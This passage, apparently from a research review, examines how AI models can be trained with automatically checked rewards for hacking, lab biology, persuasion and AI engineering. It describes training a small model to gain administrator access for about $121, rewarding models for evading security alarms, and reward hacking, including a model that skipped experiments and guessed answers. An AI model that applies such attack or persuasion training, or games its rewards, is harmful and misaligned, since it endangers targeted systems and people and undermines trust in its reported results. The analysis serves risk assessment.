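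Normann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 4B to imitate 2,000 records of successful attacks by a teacher, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against the secret-file check. The practice machines came from a generator that varied the names, passwords and file locations, and the researchers kept the details of the final test out of the generator. In that test, each model tried 12 scenarios ten times each. It had 20 rounds per attempt and could issue one or more commands in each round.

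| Model | Successes in 120 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 49 | 40.8% |
| After imitating the teacher | 95 | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 119 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

The student did not outperform its teacher. All eight of its failures came from one scenario, in which the model has to escape a container (an isolated environment) and reach the host machine. Normann and colleagues deliberately left this kind of attack out of the practice. The student succeeded in all 110 runs of the other 11 scenarios, so the teacher could at best have matched it there. Because the test was so easy for the teacher, it could not show a student overtaking it. When limited to five rounds, the student succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%, so the student had at least learned to work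 faster than a much stronger model.

In the container scenario, the student succeeded in two of ten runs. It noticed the weakness every time but usually couldn't finish the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from Google, succeeded in all ten without special training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the student knew too little about containers. This fits the idea that practice strengthens what a model can already sometimes do, but the evidence comes from one scenario and one small model.

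The imitation stage worked best when the teacher saw only what the student would see and the records included its full reasoning. In a trial on practice machines, students that learned from such records succeeded 73.2% of the time. When Normann and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a short rewrite, the success rate fell to 58.2%, barely above the 56.4% they reached with no reasoning. Companies that sell access to closed models return summaries of the reasoning, which are closer to the short rewrite.

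The reward was +1 for becoming root and −1 for failing. Normann and colleagues also tried small bonuses for speed. One rewarded finishing in fewer rounds, and models trained with it often tried familiar attacks before looking at the machine. Their success on unfamiliar machines fell from 90% after 400 training steps to 75% after 1,000, while success on the practice machines stayed high. The root check was never wrong, but the bonus for fewer rounds had taught the models to guess.

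The final model trained for 300 steps of 80 attempts, or about 24,000 attempts in total, fewer than Xiaomi uses in a single step. The two training stages cost about $121 in computing time, not counting the teacher's records, the trial runs and the tests. The finished model fits on one consumer graphics card. However, privilege escalation is only one step of an attack, and standard security courses teach the techniques in the test.

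### Flaws nobody knows about yet

So far the verifiers have had a known answer to check against, either a crash report or a machine that Normann and colleagues had made vulnerable. An attacker or defender who examines new software doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and Brumley explains that this makes the reward harder to design. If every crash earns the reward, a model can keep finding the easiest flaw and learn nothing about the others, but if the task names the flaw, the model no longer has to search. Xiaomi's descriptions name the function in which the crash must occur, so its models mostly practiced triggering flaws that someone else had found.

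Brumley's solution is to ask the model for every flaw in a program, then score how many it finds and how many of its claims are valid. Suppose a program has three known flaws and the model submits four inputs. Two trigger different known flaws, one triggers a new flaw, and one triggers none. Adding the new flaw brings the list to four, so the model has found three of the four flaws, and three of its four claims are valid.

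The grader also has to decide whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's team groups them by the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. This method is fast but approximate, and any grouping mistake makes the reward wrong.

No program can determine how many flaws remain. Brumley reports that half of the carefully prepared programs in a US defense agency's hacking contest contained flaws their makers didn't know about. In the agency's later contest for AI systems, the entrants found 18 unplanned flaws. A checker can therefore measure only what share of the known flaws a model has found.

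Checking that a machine has no usable flaw is even harder. Normann and colleagues tested models only on vulnerable machines, so they couldn't measure whether a model would recognize a secure one and stop.

Repairing a flaw is harder to check than triggering it, because a crash is enough to show that an attacker's model has succeeded. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark with 920 tasks, a model has to find a flaw, trigger it and then fix it without breaking the rest of the program. The researchers check that the program still works by running tests its developers wrote, and they describe collecting enough good tests as a significant challenge.

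### Web applications

Flaws in websites and online services rarely cause a crash. If an attacker reads another customer's records, the site may keep running as usual. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants evidence beforehand, for example a random secret in a protected file or database, and the verifier confirms the attack if the model returns the secret. It has checks of this kind for eight effects, including logging in without permission, changing a database record and running a command on the server. For the last one, the server must connect to a listening program that the model's own computer can't reach, so the model can't fake the connection.

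They also had the models judge their own attacks on artificial test programs, without such a check. Only 42% of the successes the models claimed were real, even with the most elaborate version of the system, and 19% with a simpler agent.

Oke and colleagues then tested the system on 25 real web applications with published flaws. It produced working attacks on 10 when given the public advisory, which describes a flaw and the affected part of the program. It managed 4 with only the source code and 3 with a list of suspicious code from an automatic scanner. Oke and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the flaw, not checking the attack. That explains the drop from 10 to 4, but not why 15 attacks failed even with the advisory. They ran each application only once per condition, so small differences such as 4 against 3 mean little.

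The shortage of tasks is a bigger problem for training. Each task needs a complete, running application with secrets in the right places. Oke and colleagues prepared 25, far fewer than the number of crashes in OSS-Fuzz.

Oke and colleagues' verifier confirms only the effect of an attack, so a model that gets the secret through a different flaw also passes. When the task names the flaw, they also check that the attack used the right part of the site. Some flaws leave nothing on the server to observe, such as cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in visitors' browsers. The system doesn't cover cross-site scripting or attacks that only make a site unavailable.

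### Hidden attacks and active defenders

In all of these tests, nobody watches the logs, changes a password or disconnects a machine while the model works. In a real network, an attacker often has to stay hidden for weeks, and a program can check whether it does so only to a limited extent.

A developer could build a simulated network, install security software in it and withhold the reward whenever the software raises an alarm. That check would be fast and exact, but it would teach the model to avoid detection by one product with one set of rules. Real organizations use different products and change their rules, and their staff may discover an intrusion long after it began. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence that an intrusion would go undetected in a real organization.

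A defender who reacts is harder to simulate. A fixed script responds the same way every time, so the attacking model can learn its responses. A second AI model would be less predictable, but its skill at defense would limit the training. Either way, some of what the attacking model learns will apply only to the simulation.

Long operations also slow the loop, as slow laboratory tests do. Xiaomi shortens the wait by pausing unfinished attempts at the end of a step and resuming them in the next, but an attempt may then begin under one version of the model and end under another.

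A developer can also reward intermediate results, such as each machine the model takes over in a cyber range. This gives the model more feedback to learn from, but it favors attacks that make quick, visible progress, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden may do better to wait. Real operations would test the model more accurately, but an attacker can't run thousands of them without drawing attention.

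## Biology and chemistry, where success needs a laboratory

In biology, the real test is a physical experiment, even when the work is harmless and nobody needs to hide it. Computers can check part of the work beforehand, but many experiments fail for reasons that don't appear in the written plan.

### What a computer can check

A program can check an answer by comparing it with one that researchers already know. *BioAlchemy* (2026) turns published biology research into practice questions for reinforcement learning. As with Xiaomi's crash reports, somebody else has already done the slow work of finding the answer. The comparison can still go wrong, because two correct answers may be written differently. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) reports that a checker needs to reason step by step when a scientific answer is complex or has several equivalent forms. The checker is then a language model, with the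 weaknesses that language-model judges have elsewhere.

A program can also check that a plan is consistent. In the protein experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, Smith and colleagues used a program to reject any GPT-5 design that the robots couldn't carry out, such as one that used an ingredient the laboratory didn't stock. Only two of the 480 plates they ran had a basic design fault. On one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, so every well received two ingredients and could not produce any protein. The plan had met every rule in the program, and the fault was found only after the experiment.

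Other software predicts results, such as the shape a protein will fold into. Even a very good prediction is still an estimate of what an experiment would show.

Smith and colleagues also told a language model to act as a senior scientist and to criticize and score GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. The rounds differed in other ways too, so Smith and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. But a developer who trained a model on scores like these might teach it to write plans that sound better without working better.

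### What only an experiment shows

An experiment tests a procedure together with the person or robot that carries it out. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. A correct procedure can therefore fail when the person carrying it out lacks that skill.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a harmless project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The goal was to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them, as measured by the number of bacterial colonies that grew. A robot and human scientists each carried out the usual method and a version that GPT-5 had modified. The modified version produced more colonies by a similar factor in both cases, 2.13 for the robot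 and 2.39 for the scientists. But the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower with both methods. A test that checked only whether enough colonies grew could have failed the robot and passed the scientists on the same instructions.

This makes the verifier less accurate for training. Suppose a correct procedure works 80% of the time for an experienced technician and 20% of the time for a beginner, and a wrong procedure never works. Then J (the share of correct procedures that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass) is 0.8 with the technician and 0.2 with the beginner. A model could still learn from the beginner's results, but much more slowly. Each failure would also be hard to diagnose, because the cause might be a bad instruction, a contaminated sample or a shaky hand.

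Living material also adds variation. In the Red Queen Bio project, scientists measured each of GPT-5's proposed reactions only once in the initial screen. When they retested the best eight under a wider range of conditions, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" dynamic, in which one lucky result carries a family of mediocre recipes into the next round. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because noisy measurements give some attempts above-average scores by luck.

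Repeating each measurement reduces the noise, but detecting small differences takes many repeats. After staff at Ginkgo improved the process, measurements typically varied by 17% around their mean. With that much noise, each recipe needs about 2 × (17 / 5)² ≈ 23 measurements for a 10% difference in true yield between two recipes to be twice its standard error. At the original 40%, each would need 128. Smith and colleagues took four measurements per recipe in their main screen, which is enough to find large improvements but not small ones. One of their best recipes averaged 0.78 grams per liter in the small wells, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

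Results also arrive late. The 20-hour protein reactions at Ginkgo sometimes ran for 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and one cycle of the DNA work took one to two days. In a procedure with many stages, a mistake may not become apparent until the following week, after several more steps have built on it. The final result then doesn't show which step to change.

### A trial with 153 beginners

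*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. The first group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off.

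Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model a procedure of concern to biosecurity specialists. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

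Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

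The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

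Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It still suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners a modest benefit, and that an effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely.

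Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. GPT-5 became available to participants only in about the last two weeks of the trial, better models have appeared since, and people may learn to use them better. But the trial also left out some of the difficulty, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks rather than one continuous project.

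### Why the written tests looked so different

The same generation of models looked far stronger on written tests. In AISI's tests, the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so the best models would have scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, around the time of the trial, models also beat experts for the first time on troubleshooting questions that included photographs.

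Part of the gap arises because written troubleshooting questions already describe the problem in an expert's words. A beginner first has to notice that something looks wrong, realize that it matters and describe it well enough to get a useful reply. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture.

Beginners also struggle to recognize a bad answer. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got the details of joining pieces of DNA wrong. Participants who had models requested their first materials sooner than those who didn't, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the mistakes and asked the model again.

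Participants needed some physical guidance that the models didn't give. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Completing the core sequence also required success in all three tasks, so a participant who got useful help with cell culture still failed the sequence if they then couldn't assemble the DNA.

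It is unclear whether using a model more helps people succeed at laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimate leaned toward heavier users being more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the difference was not statistically significant and the range was too wide to be conclusive. AISI says that in its own unpublished studies, beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who interacted with it more did better. Participants chose how much to use the models, so persistence might explain both heavy use and success.

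Scores on written tests have kept rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, scored 63.2% on a private test of help with laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. A written test cannot measure how much of such a gain carries over to a beginner's work in the laboratory.

A trial like Hong and colleagues' could in principle serve as a verifier, because it records whether advice worked for beginners. But the group with models produced only four completions of the core sequence in about 12,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time, which is feedback too sparse to train a model on.

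### The price of one training step

A routine test of one narrow result is much cheaper. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*, a price list written so that AI agents can place orders, lists one at $39 per sample. A customer sends a protein design, and the laboratory tests whether its cell-free mixture can make the protein. It returns a pass or fail, with images, in up to ten days.

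Suppose a developer used this test to reward a model that designs harmless proteins. The estimate below rests on five assumptions.

- Each attempt is one protein design, and the laboratory tests every one.
- The $39 includes repeat measurements. The order form offers up to three, and if each costs extra, the price could triple.
- The laboratory gives no discount for large orders.
- It can accept thousands of samples at once and always takes the full ten days.
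- Training waits for all the results of one step before it starts the next.

| Training run | Attempts | Cost at $39 each | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the size Xiaomi uses | 25,088 | $978,000 | 10 days |
| The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts | 752,640 | $29.4 million | 300 days |
| 300 steps of 80 attempts, as in Normann and colleagues' training of a small model to become administrator | 24,000 | $936,000 | 3,000 days |

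One training step graded in a laboratory would cost about three times what Xiaomi spent on grading for its entire run. Normann and colleagues' training cost about $121 in computing time. In a laboratory, it would cost nearly a million dollars and require more than eight years of waiting. A developer could shorten the wait with fewer, larger steps, but the model would get fewer chances to change its approach in response to results.

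A developer with its own laboratory would pay less per test. Ingredients cost a little over three cents per reaction, so testing 25,088 recipes four times each would use about $3,400 worth. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory.

The laboratory's capacity would then become the limit. Each plate in their project held 78 recipes, so a step the size of Xiaomi's would fill about 322 plates. The laboratory ran 238 plates in the project's last two months, its most productive period.

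Smith and colleagues write that they generated enough data to support reinforcement learning. That may be right for a narrow skill, since their total of 36,000 recipes exceeds the 24,000 attempts that Normann and colleagues needed. But 36,000 recipes would supply less than two steps of a training run like Xiaomi's. All these figures concern the easiest kind of biological question, and testing whether somebody can follow a complicated procedure would cost far more.

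### Predictions in place of experiments

One way developers have tried to get around this bottleneck is to reward a model for agreeing with a prediction. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, describes training a small language model to answer questions about genes. A typical question is whether turning down one gene in a certain type of cell will change the activity of another.

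If someone has already run the experiment, the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Otherwise, a second model, called the soft verifier, predicts the outcome, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the answer. Istrate and colleagues trained a simple soft verifier on real measurements from three types of cell, had it predict results for a fourth, and used those predictions to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They then tested the language model against real measurements from the fourth type.

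The language model did about as well as one trained on real measurements. It found more of the genes that truly changed and scored close to the other model on the other overall measures. Both beat the untrained Qwen model. Combining measurements with predictions worked better than using either alone. Istrate and colleagues added a database of known gene functions, which helped more at the start of training than at the end.

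This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because it all comes from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. The predictor also depended on experiments with other cells, so soft verification extends existing data to more questions. It would presumably work worse where few measurements exist.

Training with a soft verifier also has the same limit as imitation. Suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 70% when the true answer is "no". The language model then gets a reward of 0.7 for the wrong answer and 0.3 for the right one, so practice pushes it toward the predictor's mistake. A follower can learn from the predictor, which is in effect a teacher, and might exceed it by drawing on other knowledge, but the reward never favors the right answer where the predictor is wrong.

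*PertMind* (2026) tries to limit the damage from imperfect rewards. It trains a model to predict how genes respond to a treatment, with a main reward for the correct final answer and smaller ones for biologically consistent reasoning. It estimates the smaller rewards from gene activity and states that they don't directly measure the underlying biology. The rewards are weighted so that a response with the wrong final answer always scores below one with the right answer, however good its reasoning looks. The main reward still requires measured answers.

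A follower can also learn from a stronger model's biology answers. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to reason about biological mechanisms from examples that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and another model judged before training. The process included no experiments to correct o4-mini's errors.

### Models that direct experiments

Language models can also choose which real experiments to run, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. In the Red Queen Bio project, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 reactions per round. Scientists ran them and included the best results in the next prompt. After separate work on the two stages of the method, the scientists got 79 times as many verified copies from the same amount of DNA.

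GPT-5's existing knowledge and a simple test of its suggestions contributed more to this gain than learning from feedback did. Five rounds of proposals and results improved the first stage, joining the DNA, 2.6-fold. For the second stage, getting the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 made 13 suggestions in a single round, and the best one gave a 36-fold improvement.

The effect of the feedback at Ginkgo is also hard to separate from that of other help. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous best recipe. The laboratory had also improved two of the main ingredients by then. People wrote the robots' instructions, and GPT-5 chose recipes within the limits they set.

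Each project produced a better recipe but left GPT-5's parameters unchanged, so a new conversation without the notes would start from the old level. The records could later serve as training data, but neither project tested that.

Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories, says it has taken this further step. It describes its facilities as a verifier that runs real experiments and supplies the reward for training a reasoning model. Lila's *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* adds that the company trains open-weight models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, on the data. A follower without a strong model of its own could start the same way if it could buy the laboratory equipment.

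Neither account gives test results for the trained models. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, which introduces a podcast interview with two Lila executives, says the company has more than 10 trillion tokens of experimentally validated reasoning. That total is a poor guide to how many experiments Lila has run, because many pieces of reasoning must share a result. If an average piece were 10,000 tokens long, 10 trillion tokens would make a billion pieces, far more than any laboratory could test one by one.

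Sharing laboratory results is sensible because once something has been measured, a program can check any number of predictions about it with almost no further effort, as Istrate and colleagues did with their gene data. But a program can't use stored results to check a design that nobody has tried, and a follower model would have to work on such designs to surpass its teacher.

A laboratory also doesn't eliminate reward hacking. The Latent Space page mentions reasoning that collapsed into repetition, and a model that sometimes skipped the experiment and still got the right answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that ran the experiment.

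### Does harmless practice carry over?

A developer who practices on harmless proteins gains a dangerous capability only if the skill carries over to dangerous materials. Some of it probably does, because keeping samples clean, planning controls and working out why a run failed are much the same whatever the material. Hong and colleagues relied on this when they used a stand-in procedure to learn about a more dangerous one. Specific details may not carry over, because a recipe can depend on things that change from one material to the next.

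The nearest evidence comes from harmless tasks of different types. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trains agents in simulated laboratories, where an agent receives a scientific claim, some data and a budget for further experiments. One model practiced only on laboratory tasks of this kind. Its success rate at checking a claimed effect in new tasks rose from 57.9% after 8 training steps to 72.1% after 16, but its success rate at comparing methods, a different type of task, fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. A model that practiced on both types ended at 58.3% on checking effects and 32.8% on comparing methods.

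The fall from 17.2% to 12.5% is only three fewer successes in 64 attempts, so it may be chance. The lack of any gain is more informative, because it suggests that practice on one type of task did little to improve performance on the other. But each model had only one training run, and the laboratories were simulated.

Physical experiments also gave mixed results. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes, developed for a single glowing protein, on twelve other proteins. Six appeared in large enough amounts to see with a standard method, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The rest would need more work.

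Training on a wider range of tasks may help. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that biology models trained on a mixture of tasks did significantly better than models trained on a single task, and Lila's executives claim that knowledge of drug-like molecules helped their model with materials for capturing carbon. Both cases involve related scientific questions, and Lila is describing its own product.

Early evidence cited by AISI suggests, however, that harmless knowledge does not carry over completely to harmful skills. Removing certain harmful sources from a model's training data can apparently prevent it from learning harmful skills while it keeps the harmless ones, though AISI says it remains unclear how precise and effective the technique is in practice. None of these studies directly measures the step from harmless to hazardous laboratory work, and an experiment that did would be hard to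 justify.

### How chemistry differs

Chemistry is easier to check with software, because a program can read a molecule's structure and calculate many of its properties, such as how strongly it repels water. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes MolReasoner, a model trained first on reasoning written by GPT-4 and then with reinforcement learning, using chemistry rules that a program can check. Another system in that survey uses chemical software to confirm that a model has identified a molecule's structure correctly. A follower can run checks like these thousands of times without a laboratory.

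Measurements in chemistry can also be easier to speed up than those in biology. Lila's executives say one team rebuilt a test of how much gas a material absorbs to run about 2,500 times faster. They are less hopeful about biology. One said in the interview that you can't make the ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) go faster. Pure chemicals also tend to behave the same way from batch to batch, while living cells often don't.

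A calculation doesn't show whether a reaction will work, how much product it will yield or whether someone can carry it out safely. As in biology, answering those questions takes materials, equipment and a skilled person.

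## Persuasion and AI research, checked by surveys and by experiments

Testing whether a message persuades requires people who might change their minds, but no laboratory. Researchers usually ask participants how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let them discuss it by text with an AI model, and then ask again. A control group chats with a model about something neutral. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. Some studies measure an action instead, such as how much of a small bonus participants give to charity.

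AISI and its university partners have run some of the largest of these experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical combination of model and instructions moved opinion by 9.4 points. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

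### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading models with people who persuade in competitions or for a living in their June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

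| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second round after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

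Much of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A follower model can also write quickly, so it would have at least this part of the advantage.

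In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say that models and people differ overall in persuasiveness. The later contests with debaters and canvassers used newer models and gave the humans more time and money to prepare.

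### Opinions, actions and time

A change of opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions by entering a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, those that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures. The correlation was 0.05, which indicates almost no relationship, but with so few combinations the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

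The second experiment supported the same conclusion. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A model that practiced persuasion with opinion surveys as feedback might therefore improve at changing opinions without becoming much better at getting people to act.

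The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contests with debaters, after 5 to 10 months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell from zero. When the participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A developer who wanted to reward lasting influence would have to wait months for each result.

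### People as a training signal

Even the immediate check is awkward to use for training, because collecting conversations is slow. The 2025 study took just over five months to collect about 91,000 of them. At that pace, the 25,088 attempts in one step of Xiaomi's training would take about six weeks. At £12 an hour, roughly what participants in the debating contests earned, a nine-minute conversation costs about £1.80. One step would then cost about £45,000, a small fraction of the $978,000 estimated for the same number of protein tests.

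The results are also very noisy, because some people change their minds easily and others hardly at all. The margins of error in the debating contests imply that the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of roughly 18 points. To show that one version of a model is 3 points more persuasive than another, with a standard error of 1.5 points on the difference, a developer would need about 2 × (18 / 1.5)² = 288 conversations with each version.

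Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the contests. How strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. Practicing against human opinion alone therefore doesn't reward a model for staying truthful.

### Training a predictor on real conversations

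In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a soft verifier could replace the respondents. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. A persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. They tried this with two of Meta's open-weight Llama models and tested the results on new human participants.

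The predictor added 2.3 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. The predictor added only 0.6 points on average for closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models generate very similar replies each time, which leaves the predictor little to choose between.

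Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them only 0.26 points more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a conversation can look highly persuasive because the listener was easy to sway.

The experiment shows that a predictor can replace people for choosing among replies, but it didn't test full reinforcement learning, because the predictor's scores weren't used to update the persuading model's parameters. Choosing the best of 12 replies gives little opportunity to exploit the predictor's mistakes, whereas thousands of training steps would give a model many chances to find replies that score well but persuade nobody. Even this mild selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

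A predictor also needs real conversations to learn from. At the same pay rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which many organizations could afford. AISI's policy is not to share its transcripts, both because they contain personal data and because transcripts with measured outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model.

### Simulated listeners

A language model can also play the listener, which requires no human data. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a larger Llama model. The smaller model became significantly more persuasive to simulated listeners but remained less persuasive than leading models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that reads the simulated listener's internal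 state after each turn and rewards the persuader for partial progress. The skill carried over to simulated listeners that were not used in training.

Simulated listeners are poor substitutes for people, though. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired replies that had changed the poster's mind with replies to the same post that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge each one. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which gives them a J, the measure of a verifier's accuracy, of between 0.08 and 0.18.

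These errors follow a pattern, whereas random errors would only slow training. People responded more to replies that brought in new ideas, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A persuader trained against them would learn to persuade language models. A panel of several models would not remove the problem, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

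Automated persuasion tests also rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Some of the differences arose because models refused the manipulative tasks, which counted as a score of zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

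### AI engineering, which a test run can score

Some AI research can be checked almost as cleanly as software crashes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. A timer gives the score. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

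These are Anthropic's own figures for one small program. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and companies have presumably already optimized the code for their largest training runs, so gains there would be much smaller. But the test has most of what a training loop needs. It costs little to run, it gives a graded score, and a developer can make many tasks like it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 automatically checked machine-learning tasks, built largely from datasets and past contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website.

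A score from a small experiment may not hold at full scale. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, where checking a finding costs far more than in a small experiment.

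### Research that needs a judge

In both Anthropic projects, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Speed can be measured automatically, but whether a question is worth asking or an answer matters cannot. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

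The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those in the original research, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

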